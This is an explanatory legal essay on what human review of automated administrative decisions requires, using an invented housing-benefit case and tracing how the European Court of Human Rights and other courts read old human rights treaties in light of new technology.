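# Interpreting human oversight requirements for automated administrative decisions as technology changes

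## What is an automated administrative decision, and what is human review for?

An administrative decision is a decision that a public authority makes about a particular person or firm under its legal powers, such as granting a building permit, refusing a visa or stopping a benefit. *The Administration and You* (2024), the Council of Europe's handbook of administrative law for its member states, gives a similar definition. It counts companies as "individuals", treats private bodies as public authorities when they exercise public powers, and excludes judges' decisions. Some administrative decisions follow mechanically from the facts, such as starting a pension at a fixed age. Others involve discretionary power, meaning that the authority may choose whichever of several lawful outcomes it thinks most appropriate.

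An automated administrative decision is one that software makes or largely determines. Many laws require a human to take part in such decisions or review them afterwards, but few explain what that person has to do. A court can try to fill this gap by reading older legal texts in light of present conditions, which lawyers call evolutive interpretation. Before asking whether that works, it helps to know what the software does and what people expect of the human.

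### From sorting files to deciding them

In its lightest form, automation sorts files for people to decide. After Brexit, residents from other European countries had to apply for permission to stay in the United Kingdom, and by March 2023 the government had received more than 7.2 million applications. Software categorised them and sent the complex ones to more senior officers, who then decided. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, calls this automated triage. She distinguishes it from automated suspicion, where software marks a person for investigation. For example, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool that sorts engaged couples into green and red to detect sham marriages. A red result can lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days.

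Officials use the word "triage" for both, which obscures the difference between them. An earlier Home Office tool graded visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the ministry defended it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Yet applicants of certain nationalities waited longer, and officers refused them more often. The ministry withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it.

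Software can also recommend an answer or supply the evidence for one. Canada's Refugee Protection Division withdrew refugee status from two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding that they were Kenyan, not Somali. Its main evidence was a photo comparison from facial recognition software. Humans made the decision, and the Federal Court of Canada later found it unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

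Finally, software can make the decision itself. A decision is solely automated when no human takes a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. Norway's immigration directorate lets a system grant family residence permits and citizenship by itself, and a caseworker handles every application the system does not approve. The EU regulation on ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, follows the same design. Michigan's unemployment agency instead automated decisions against people. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the agency's system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when no answer came, all without any official taking part.

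A system that recommends decisions can come to determine them without any change to its software. Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, distinguishes supportive from determinative systems but calls the distinction somewhat artificial, because an official without the time or expertise to disagree may turn a supportive system into a determinative one.

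### Fixed rules, learned scores and agents

The oldest systems apply fixed rules. Programmers translate a statute into instructions such as "if rent is above X and income is below Y, pay Z". The same facts always produce the same result, and an official can trace which rule produced it. Mistakes tend to occur in the translation. Crootof and colleagues note that programming even a speed limit requires many choices that the legislature never made.

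A learned risk score relies on patterns found in data about people, rather than on a rule that someone wrote. Developers give the data to a program, which finds the patterns and uses them to score or flag new cases. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes several such models at Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish authority that pays most welfare benefits. One was trained to detect maternity benefit fraud using roughly 30 known cases. Another, "Really single", looks for people who receive benefits as single persons but may not be single. Its known inputs include income, marital status, length of stay in the area, and the floor space and number of rooms of the home. It isolates outliers, recipients whose data look unlike everyone else's, but unusual data do not establish that a person has a partner. The authority blacked out the weight of each input in the documents it released,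 so outsiders cannot tell which inputs matter.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes text in response to instructions. It becomes an agent when it can also operate other software and work through a task in steps, such as opening a file, querying a register, writing to the applicant and drafting the decision. An agent may therefore sort, recommend and decide within a single case. It also gives reasons in fluent prose, but these may not match what led it to the result. A reviewer may then fail to notice that the real explanation is missing, which would be obvious if the system gave only a score. Supervisory bodies have begun to take an interest in conversational systems. The Danish Ombudsman is asking selected municipalities about chatbots and voicebots that citizens deal with directly, and about tools that support casework (*The Ombudsman inquires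 about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing*, 2026).

### The case of Ms A

In an invented case, Ms A receives housing benefit from her city. The city's system infers from its data that she lives with a partner she has not declared, and it stops the benefit. An official confirms the decision.

The Danish system is the nearest real counterpart, but "Really single" only flags people for investigation. Udbetaling Danmark told Amnesty International that any action depends on a caseworker reviewing and processing the individual case. Amnesty accepts that caseworkers review the flagged cases, but objects that the flagging itself already violates rights to privacy and equality, among others.

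### Deciding, reviewing, overseeing, judging

The phrase "a human in the loop" covers several activities that lawyers often treat as one. An official may make the decision, with or without the help of software. Human review is a person's examination of one particular decision, before or after it takes effect, with power to change it. Human oversight is broader, because a person monitors the whole system for problems while it operates and can intervene or shut it down. Judicial review is a court's examination of the decision.

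Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the human's role by what happens if she does nothing. She is a gate if no decision can issue without her, as when her approval is required, and a switch if the decision issues anyway but she can stop or alter it, as when she has a short period to veto it. An official who must click "approve" on every file is a gate even if she never reads one, but on their account this does not make her an overseer, because oversight takes preparation and a real capacity to intervene. As they apply the test to EU law, the wording of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions, seems to require a gate, while the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight calls for a switch that works. They conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

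That seems right for cases overall, though it is less reassuring to an individual. A supervisor who monitors error rates across a whole city may do excellent work without ever opening Ms A's file. Timing also matters to her. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a study of recruitment, distinguishes an appeal, which provides further review by a human, from an opt-out, which involves a human from the start. A benefit claimant who can only appeal may go without rent money until someone reviews the case.

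Courts review decisions differently from officials. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), judges usually examine the record of the decision and the reasons the authority relied on at the time. The US Supreme Court distrusts reasons that an agency supplies afterwards. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, treats a missing statement of reasons as a defect separate from whether the decision is lawful in substance. A court might therefore annul the decision to stop Ms A's benefit because it lacked reasons, without finding out whether she has a partner. An official on review can ask whether the decision is right and replace it if it is wrong. The court also depends on the official, because the judge has little to examine if the official keeps no record of what she considered.

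### What people want from the reviewer

Legislators who require human involvement seldom explain its purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for the human, including some, such as preserving jobs, that have little to do with the person affected by the decision. Six purposes recur in arguments about administrative decisions, and a reviewer who serves one may be useless for another.

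The most familiar purpose of human review is catching errors. An audit in Michigan found that 93 percent of the fraud findings MIDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers added, and 44 percent is still a high error rate. To catch errors, a reviewer needs the underlying data, an independent way of checking them, and enough distance to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The reviewer does not need to meet anyone and may not need to work file by file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that one or a few central systems would allow more rigorous testing and correction than human adjudicators can. If so, finding errors is largely a task for oversight of the system rather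 than review of individual cases.

Attending to individual circumstances is a different job, because the software may have applied the general rule correctly and still reached a bad result. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of a medical treatment, although the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Similarly, Ms A might have a partner who cannot pay any rent. A reviewer can act on that only if she learns of it and the law lets her depart from the standard outcome. Where the statute leaves no discretion, she can only note the hardship and confirm the stop.

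Hearing the person requires contact. Someone has to tell Ms A what the city believes about her, so that she can respond, and then listen to her before deciding. A second official who rechecks the registers without contacting her may be very accurate but still hasn't heard her.

To give reasons for a decision, a reviewer must understand the system well enough to explain its output. Otherwise she writes a justification after the fact, which may make the decision look more legitimate without improving it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* links reasons to contestation because people must understand the grounds for a decision to contest it.

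Another purpose of human review is to make someone responsible for the decision. The Council of Europe handbook argues that because machines cannot be held accountable, everyone should treat their decisions as if public officials had made them. This makes the authority responsible even if no one reviews the decision. Holding a particular official responsible is fair only if she had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. Without them, she becomes what Crootof and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and shielding the people who designed or bought the system.

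Dignity is the hardest of the six purposes to define. On the strong version of the argument, a machine that settles an important matter about a person treats her as an object, however accurate it is. A human must therefore decide from the start, because later review comes too late. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". On a weaker version, the human matters because of what she does for the person, such as listening or explaining, so dignity adds little to the purposes already described. The choice between the two versions matters as software improves, because better software weakens the case for a reviewer who looks for errors but does not weaken the strong argument from dignity.

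### Which law applies, and who interprets it

Three layers of law are relevant to a case like Ms A's in Europe. One consists of human rights treaties, above all the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets. The Convention protects private and family life and property, and guarantees an effective remedy. Its right to a fair trial covers legal challenges to administrative decisions if the outcome is decisive for the person's civil rights and obligations. That right does not cover tax and immigration disputes, although authorities automate heavily in both fields. In 2024 the Council of Europe added a Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, which has no court of its own.

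EU legislation adds another layer of rules. National data protection authorities are the first to apply much of it, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. Palmiotto shows that the GDPR and the AI Act divide the field awkwardly. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions apply to any technology, but only where no human is meaningfully involved. The AI Act's main duties can apply even where an official decides, but only to systems that meet its definition of AI and count as high-risk. A simple rule-based program that refuses benefits on its own may therefore fall under the GDPR's special rules but outside the AI Act. A score produced by machine learning that an official takes into account may fall under the AI Act but outside the GDPR's special rules.

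National administrative law governs everything else, and national courts interpret it. Wolswinkel gathered reports from 24 member states of the Council of Europe and found little administrative legislation specifically about automated decisions, and even less about AI. Courts in those countries therefore rely on general principles, such as the duty to give reasons, which judges developed with human officials in mind. All three layers would apply to Ms A's case, which would begin before a national court. That court could refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and if she lost at every national level, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

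The wording of the law would not help any of these judges much. Data protection authorities interpret the GDPR as requiring "meaningful" human intervention. The AI Act uses the phrase "effectively overseen". The 1950 Convention and most codes of administrative procedure enacted since then do not mention the subject. An official's confirmation of the stop might satisfy all of these texts or none, depending on how a court interprets them. By the time a court does so, the city may have replaced the system that stopped Ms A's benefit with one that works quite differently.

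## How do courts read old human rights texts in new conditions?

A judge applying the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights to the software that stopped Ms A's benefit starts with the general rules for interpreting treaties. States codified these rules in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. International courts regard them as customary law, so the rules also apply to older treaties such as the European Convention.

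Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to act in good faith and give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider any later agreement between the parties on its meaning, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. Under Article 32, they may consult the preparatory work (the negotiators' drafts and records) to confirm a meaning they have already reached, or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result. Article 33 covers treaties in several languages, such as the European Convention, which is equally authentic in English and French. Where the versions differ, judges look for the meaning that best reconciles them.

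Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leave open whether a word's ordinary meaning is its meaning at signature or on the day of the dispute. *Treaties over Time and Human Rights* (Arévalo Narváez and Patarroyo Ramírez, 2017) traces this to the drafting of the convention. A 1964 draft referred to the international law in force when the parties concluded the treaty. Some members of the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that prepared the text, thought this dealt inadequately with later changes in the law, and the Commission removed the reference to time. It has since concluded that evolutive interpretation, which allows a term's meaning to change over time, must result from the ordinary process of interpretation under Articles 31 and 32.

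### What "commerce" means on the San Juan River

In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice settled, for one class of treaties, whether words keep the meaning they had when the treaty was made. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for the purposes of commerce ("comercio"). Nicaragua argued that commerce meant trade in goods in 1858, so the right did not cover carrying tourists. Costa Rica argued that the word covered almost any dealings between people, including trips by officials who brought health care and schooling to riverside villages.

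The Court accepted neither reading. It looked for the parties' common intention when they made the treaty, but noted that parties may intend a word's meaning to change. It presumes that they did if they used a generic term whose meaning they knew was likely to evolve, and made the treaty for a very long or unlimited time. "Commerce" is generic because it refers to a whole class of activity, and the treaty was perpetual, so the present meaning governed. Under that meaning, carrying passengers for a real price is commerce, even if they are tourists. The officials' trips fell outside the right because they were part of a non-commercial public service.

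On this reasoning, judges who update a word carry out the parties' intention. The presumption has limits, and the Court recalled cases in which it had kept to the original meaning. In 1952, for example, it read "dispute" in an 1836 treaty between the United States and Morocco as people in Morocco had understood the word when the treaty was made. The commentary *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011) observes that, before this judgment, lawyers had associated evolutive interpretation mainly with human rights treaties. The judgment made clear that it also belongs to general international law.

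In *Interpretation of the European Convention on Human Rights*, a talk he gave as a judge and former President of the Strasbourg Court, Sicilianos applies the same reasoning to the Convention. The Convention uses generic terms, has no end date, and refers in its preamble to the "further realisation" of human rights as well as their maintenance. The argument works well for a phrase like "private life". But the intention is only presumed, and nobody has to show that the negotiators of 1950 had it. The presumption also doesn't establish what the new meaning is. A judge needs evidence for that, and the Strasbourg Court has developed its own practice on what evidence is sufficient.

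### A birching and a separation

The practice goes back to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting an older pupil. Two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him. Article 3 of the Convention prohibits "degrading" punishment, and the island's Attorney-General argued that birching was not degrading because it did not outrage local opinion. About 31,000 of the island's 45,000 voters had signed a petition to keep birching.

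The Court replied that the Convention is "a living instrument", so judges have to read it according to the conditions of their own day, and that it could not help being influenced by commonly accepted standards in the penal policy of the Council of Europe's member states. By six votes to one, it found a violation. Later judgments often repeat the "living instrument" passage, but the evidence behind it was thin. Without going through the member states one by one, the Court remarked that the great majority did not, "it appears", use judicial corporal punishment. It also remarked that the island had had its legislation under review for years.

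Much of the reasoning in *Tyrer* did not depend on changing standards. The Court objected that the authorities had treated Tyrer as an object in their power and had assaulted his dignity and physical integrity. Supporters of the strong argument from dignity make a similar complaint about automated decisions, but the Court was objecting to state violence inflicted by humans.

A year later, the European Court of Human Rights used a different principle in *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), that the Convention guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", not "theoretical or illusory". Johanna Airey wanted a judicial separation from her husband, who, according to the Council of Europe's summary *Airey v. Ireland*, was a violent alcoholic. Only the High Court could grant one, and she could not find a lawyer she could afford. The Irish government answered that she was free to appear without a lawyer.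 The Court examined whether she could really have presented her own case. The procedure was complex, she would have had to prove cruelty, perhaps with expert witnesses, and she was emotionally involved. In all 255 separation proceedings brought in Ireland between 1972 and 1978, the petitioner had a lawyer. She therefore had no effective right of access to a court.

The Court left the remedy to Ireland, which could pay for lawyers or simplify the procedure. It also rejected the argument that the Convention should have no social or economic consequences, again referring to present-day conditions. But the main principle in *Airey*, that people must be able to use their rights in practice, does not depend on anything having changed since 1950. Lawyers who argue about automated decisions often need this principle more than the living instrument doctrine. If national law entitles Ms A to have an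 official review her case, they can cite *Airey* to ask whether that official could have changed the result. The case helps less with the prior question of whether she has that entitlement, because the principle applies only once a right exists.

### How the Strasbourg Court shows that a standard has changed

The Court most often uses evidence of European consensus, meaning common ground among European states' laws and treaties. Consensus narrows the margin of appreciation, the latitude that the Court leaves to states, and varied practice widens it. According to Sicilianos, the Court's own researchers compare national legislation and case law, and national supreme courts now contribute to the work. He thinks they are looking for the kind of later practice mentioned in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. That is a generous reading, because Article 31 requires practice that establishes the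 parties' agreement about the treaty. If thirty parliaments each reform their welfare law for domestic reasons, they have not obviously agreed on anything about the European Convention.

The result also depends on what the researchers count. In *Vallianatos v. Greece* (2013), the Court considered a Greek law that created civil unions for different-sex couples only. Many European states had no civil unions, so Greece did not have to introduce them. But nearly all the states that had them also admitted same-sex couples, and on that basis the Court found discrimination by sixteen votes to one. A survey of human review would likewise give different results depending on whether it counted states that require an official to approve every automated refusal or states that offer some human review after such a refusal.

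The European Court of Human Rights looked beyond Europe in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002). British law still treated Goodwin, a transgender woman, as a man, so she could not draw her state pension at 60, as other women did, and had to keep paying contributions until 65. The Court had rejected comparable complaints against the United Kingdom in 1986, 1990, 1997 and 1998. It explained that its earlier judgments do not formally bind it, but that it needs a good reason to depart from them. It added that without a "dynamic and evolutive approach" it could become an obstacle to reform.

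Liberty, a British human rights organisation, submitted a survey of national laws that found no increase since its earlier study in the number of European states giving full legal recognition to a transgender person's new gender. Recognition had advanced outside Europe, in countries such as Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Singapore. The Court gave this continuing international trend more weight than the lack of a common European approach. It found unanimously that the United Kingdom had violated both the right to respect for private life and the right to marry, although Liberty could confirm for only 54 percent of the Convention states that transgender people were able to marry in their new gender.

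It is hard to derive a threshold for consensus from these figures. In *Mugemangango v. Belgium* (2020), 32 of the 38 states surveyed let courts hear disputes about election results, but the Court declined to make that compulsory. The comparison suggests that consensus is one consideration among several, and that how much of it the Court looks for depends partly on the seriousness of the harm and the quality of the government's reasons.

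New facts can matter too, though not always the ones that litigants expect. In *Goodwin*, the Court noted that scientists still had not established the cause of what it called transsexualism, but it gave more weight to the fact that doctors widely recognised and treated the condition. It was also struck that the United Kingdom's National Health Service had provided Goodwin's surgery, yet the law then refused to recognise the result.

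The European Court of Human Rights went further in its use of treaties in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). Turkish courts had retroactively annulled a collective agreement between a union of municipal civil servants and a local authority. In the 1970s the Court had refused to treat collective bargaining as an essential part of the right to form and join trade unions, but it now held that bargaining had become essential. ECHR Blog's *Clarification of Trade Union Rights* (2008) reported that the Court relied on international developments and changes in national law. The international material included conventions of the International Labour Organization and the work of international supervisory bodies, according to the case summary *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* by ITCILO, the organisation's training centre.

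Turkey objected that the Court was holding it to articles of the European Social Charter that it had opted out of. The Court answered that a state need not have ratified every instrument the judges consult, if the instruments show a continuous evolution and common ground among modern societies. This fits poorly with the Vienna Convention, which refers to rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The better explanation is that the Court used the Charter as evidence of what European states now think the right includes, not as a rule binding on Turkey. A court could use the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in the same way, even against a state that has not ratified it.

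### A freedom that the drafters left out

The applicant in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016) was a human rights organisation studying how the police chose defence lawyers for suspects who had none. It asked police departments for the names of the lawyers and the number of times each had been appointed, and two departments refused. The organisation relied on Article 10 of the Convention, under which freedom of expression includes freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". This wording made its claim harder because it does not mention a freedom to *seek* information. An early draft, modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, had included the word, but the negotiators dropped it in 1950.

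The Court nevertheless found a violation, by fifteen votes to two. It found no record of any discussion explaining why the word disappeared, so it did not treat the drafting history as decisive. Sicilianos thinks the result was legitimate because the article states what the freedom "shall include", which leaves room for aspects it does not list. The Court was therefore supplementing the text without contradicting it. He also argues that access to information served the article's purpose where a person needed the information to speak.

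The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that expressly protects the freedom to seek information, persuades him most. Every state party to the European Convention has also ratified the Covenant. The Court was therefore holding Hungary to a commitment that Hungary had already accepted under the Covenant.

The new right was also narrower than a general right to official documents. The Court asked why the applicant wanted the information, whether the information was of public interest, whether the applicant acted as a public watchdog, as journalists and campaign groups do, and whether the authorities already had the information available. As a precedent for human review, the case shows that silence in the text, and even a deletion by the drafters, need not defeat a claim. But few claims will have the support of a fifty-year-old binding treaty that every party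 to the Convention has ratified.

### Evolution under other human rights systems

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, is less concerned with counting national laws. It reads the treaty together with the *corpus iuris*, the whole body of international human rights law, including non-binding declarations. Arévalo Narváez and Patarroyo Ramírez find that this has allowed the court to add guarantees to those in the original text. In a 2001 case about the Awas Tingni community in Nicaragua, for example, it read the right to property as protecting land that an indigenous community holds in common. More recently, it has recognised informational self-determination, meaning control over data about oneself, as a separate right. A claimant who wants a human to review an automated decision would probably find this court more receptive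 than the one in Strasbourg.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors the 1966 Covenant, also treats its treaty as a living instrument. In 1993 it allowed Canada to extradite a man to the United States, where he might face the death penalty. It changed its position in *Judge v. Canada* (2003), holding that a country without the death penalty may not send a person to face execution. It cited a broadening international consensus in favour of abolition. States do not regard the Committee's views as binding in the way that a judgment is, so the Committee can change its position more easily, but governments can also ignore its views more easily.

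Canadian courts use the metaphor of a "living tree", which comes from a 1929 ruling that women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate under the constitution of 1867. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, described the constitution as a tree that could grow within its natural limits. Judges interpreting a national constitution do not have to ask what dozens of other states accept. Canadian legislatures can also override some constitutional rights for renewable five-year periods, whereas a government that dislikes a Strasbourg interpretation would need the other parties' agreement to amend the Convention.

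### A new device or a new rule?

All of these courts call their work interpretation, but the word covers two operations. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, distinguishes applying existing law to new circumstances, which courts do every day, from dynamic interpretation, his term for evolutive interpretation, which changes the content of the law to some extent. For example, the 1966 Covenant protects the freedom to impart information through "any other media" of a person's choice. A court that applies this to email doesn't change the rule, because only the technology is new and people's interest in communicating is the same. But a court shifts the balance between free speech and other rights if it decides that online platforms must remove harmful content more actively than newspapers ever had to.

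Shany concedes that the line between the two is often hard to draw. To draw it, he asks whether the court is protecting an existing human need under new technical conditions or a completely new one. He also asks where the new meaning comes from. He identifies three possible sources of a treaty's meaning: the language the parties agreed on, the drafters' common intention at the time, and the legitimate expectations of the states parties, which may change with law, society and technology.

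Each of the three sources has weaknesses. Words express an intention imperfectly, many states joined treaties they had not helped draft, and expectations may differ between governments. Shany considers an interpretation most convincing when all three sources support it, although courts often rely on the language alone. He allows more freedom with human rights treaties because their drafters chose abstract words such as "inhuman treatment". Interpreters of these treaties tend to follow the drafters' general intention to protect people from serious wrongs rather than the specific list of wrongs the drafters had in mind.

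Shany applies this scheme to a right to a human decision, which some lawyers derive from the right to privacy. The language of privacy may be wide enough to support this, but he doubts that the drafters of human rights treaties intended to regulate people's dealings with AI systems, and he sees too little evidence that states now expect the right to privacy to do so. He also argues persuasively that if a program replaces an official and uses the same data, the intrusion into the person's private life remains much the same. People object instead to the loss of dignity, participation and fairness. Shany concludes that courts could plausibly read some aspects of a right to a human decision into existing treaties, but that a broad right to algorithmic transparency would be much harder to find there.

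His test is useful, but its result depends on how one describes the need. Ms A's lawyer would be wise to say that she needs someone to listen to her side before the city takes away her rent money. That need is far older than computers, so protecting it against a new device looks like an ordinary application of the old text. If she says instead that she needs a *human being* to decide, the need appears new, since nobody had to ask for one when there was no alternative.

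### DNA profiles, cable traffic and faces

The Strasbourg Court has decided several cases about new technology. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from an eleven-year-old boy, who was later acquitted of attempted robbery, and from Michael Marper, whose prosecution for harassing his partner was dropped. British law allowed the police to keep the material indefinitely, regardless of the person's age or the gravity of the offence. No other legal system in the Council of Europe went as far. The Court held unanimously that this blanket and indiscriminate power violated the right to respect for private life.

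For DNA, the Court mainly applied an existing rule to a new technique, since private life had long included information about a person's health and family relationships. It did change its position on fingerprints, holding that merely keeping them interferes with private life, which earlier decisions had doubted. It also accepted that people may reasonably worry about future uses of their stored data, given how quickly genetics and information technology are developing. So the present-day conditions considered in evolutive interpretation can include a risk of later misuse.

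The Court held in the judgment that a state "claiming a pioneer role" in developing new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". Governments that automate early cannot easily avoid this responsibility. Under the ordinary logic of consensus, the first state to adopt a technology should have a wide margin of appreciation, because there is no common practice to hold against it. The holding removes much of that advantage. The Council of Europe's guide *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* now repeats it as a general principle for AI.

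*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) came closer to changing the rule. Campaign groups and journalists challenged the bulk interception that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed in 2013. British agencies collected traffic from internet cables and searched it with selectors, such as email addresses. The Court's existing safeguards dated from an era of targeted wiretaps. National law had to specify, for example, which offences could justify interception and whose telephones the authorities might tap. Those conditions were poorly suited to bulk interception, because agencies collected the data before looking for suspects.

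The Court therefore wrote a new test. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk but required "end-to-end safeguards": an independent body must authorise the operation at the start, the agency must internally approve any selector linked to an identifiable person, and the operation must be subject to independent supervision and later review. The British system failed partly because a government minister authorised the warrants. The Court modified its own test but not the text of the Convention. Not every change favoured the individual. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected that the Court had accepted surveillance of people who were not suspected of anything.

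*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned facial recognition. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. The police found pictures of this on social media, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The Russian government did not admit to using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require the police to record its use. The Strasbourg Court inferred that the police had used it, because they identified him so quickly and there was no other explanation. It found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of expression.

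In *Glukhin*, the Court largely applied existing law. It already required states to justify their use of sensitive personal data, and it applied that requirement to Russia. But it added that live facial recognition demands the highest level of justification, a refinement it could not have made before the technology existed. Shany's line is therefore as hard to locate in practice as he suggests, because a court may cross it in one sentence of a judgment that otherwise applies settled law.

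There was much less law to apply to automated administrative decisions. In November 2024, the Court's Registry, which assists the judges, prepared the background paper *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for a judicial seminar. The paper described the legal landscape for AI, in both regulation and case law, as still "in its initial stages". In its guide, the Council of Europe expects the Court to apply the living instrument doctrine to AI but does not predict the result.

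The technology cases would help Ms A with only part of her complaint. They concern what the state may collect and infer about people, so she could use them to challenge how the city assembled data about her home. They offer less support for her wish to have a person look at her case. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court considered the need for safeguards greatest at the end of the process, when an analyst examines a particular person's communications. Human review was the most serious intrusion there, but Ms A wants it as a protection, so she would have to base that claim on rights to a hearing, a remedy or a court.

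## Do general human rights guarantees already require human review?

The right to a court is the best developed of the guarantees Ms A could use. Article 6 of the Convention entitles people to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when their "civil rights and obligations" are being determined. Article 13 adds a right to an effective remedy, and the Strasbourg Court has derived rules about fair decision-making from Article 8, which protects private life and the home. A judge would have to infer any duty of human review from the general terms of these articles.

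### Which disputes Article 6 covers

Article 6 covers much more than disputes between private persons. In *Ringeisen v. Austria* (1971), the Court held that a public commission's refusal to approve a land sale determined civil rights. The Court asked whether the proceedings were decisive for private rights, and gave little weight to the branch of law or the kind of authority involved. Zrvandyan counts this among the leading cases in *Casebook on European fair trial standards in administrative justice* (2016).

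The Court extended Article 6 to welfare benefits in stages, starting with those resembling private insurance in *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986). In *Salesi v. Italy* (1993), it included a disability allowance funded from general revenue rather than the claimant's contributions. The Court reasoned that the refusal affected Enrica Salesi's means of subsistence, and that legislation gave her a personal claim to the money. Ms A's housing benefit fits that description, and the Court has since applied Article 6 to housing benefit.

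Article 6 still does not cover immigration decisions. In *Maaouia v. France* (2000), a Tunisian man whom a French court had banned from the country for ten years complained about how long the courts took to lift the ban. The Grand Chamber, the Court's seventeen-judge formation for its most important cases, held that decisions on the entry, stay and deportation of foreigners do not determine civil rights. It relied partly on Protocol No. 7 to the Convention, in which states had agreed on separate safeguards for lawfully resident foreigners facing expulsion. Those safeguards would have been largely unnecessary if Article 6 already protected these people.

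The 1984 protocol allows the foreigner to have her case reviewed and to have someone represent her before the competent authority "or a person or persons designated by that authority". This wording mentions persons in connection with review, but it doesn't establish that a person must carry out the review, because the authority itself is the first alternative.

Tax disputes are outside Article 6 too, under *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001). Whether the article applies depends on the right at stake, not the person's status. In 2022, the European Court of Human Rights applied it to emergency accommodation for asylum seekers, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which the Registry prepares and which does not bind the judges. A migrant could therefore invoke Article 6 if software refused her emergency accommodation, but not if it refused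 her a visa.

### A judge later, and perhaps no official earlier

Where Article 6 applies, it does not require the first decision-maker to be a tribunal. Administrative authorities could hardly function if it did. The Court accepts a decision by a body that lacks independence or otherwise fails Article 6, provided the person can then go to a tribunal that has full jurisdiction and complies with Article 6. Full jurisdiction means that, in principle, the tribunal can examine every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute.

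A city could therefore let software stop Ms A's benefit without an official's involvement and still comply with Article 6, if an independent tribunal later examined her case in full. The only human the article may require is the judge who hears the case afterwards. Ms A would go without the money in the meantime, because Article 6 does not generally require an authority to suspend its decision while a court considers it.

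A court often counts as having "full" jurisdiction even though its powers of review are limited. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a council had ordered a farmer to demolish two buildings. A planning inspector heard his appeal, but the inspector was not independent of the government, and the High Court could not rehear the facts. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 6. It looked at the subject matter of the decision, the procedure before the inspector, and the points the farmer wanted to dispute. If the earlier procedure already meets many of Article 6's requirements, the reviewing court's scrutiny can be lighter.

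The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Fazia Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015) shows what an official's review can contribute. Birmingham City Council owed housing to Ali, a homeless mother of two. When she turned down a flat it offered, the council said its duty had ended. Ali replied that she had never received the written offer that the law required. A review officer employed by the council interviewed her by telephone and concluded that the letter had arrived. On appeal, the county court could consider only points of law, and the judge declined to hear evidence about the letter.

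The Court agreed with Ali that the housing was a civil right and that the officer was not an independent tribunal. It still found no violation, because the procedure as a whole had included a due enquiry into the facts. The officer had to be senior to the original decision-maker and uninvolved in the first decision. Ali, or someone representing her, could make representations, which the officer had to consider. The officer also had to give reasons for an adverse decision and tell Ali about her right of appeal. Ali had also viewed the flat and rejected it for reasons unconnected with the letter, so the Court saw no injustice in the result.

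*Ali* can be used to argue both for and against automating decisions. Most of what the Court praised was careful human review, so a city that abolishes it loses its best argument for limited judicial review. But the judgment also describes a welfare scheme as covering "a multitude of small cases", which the state should handle economically as well as fairly, and governments that automate will quote that passage. The human contact was also open to criticism, since Ali maintained that she had misunderstood the telephone interview and thought the officer was asking about a different flat.

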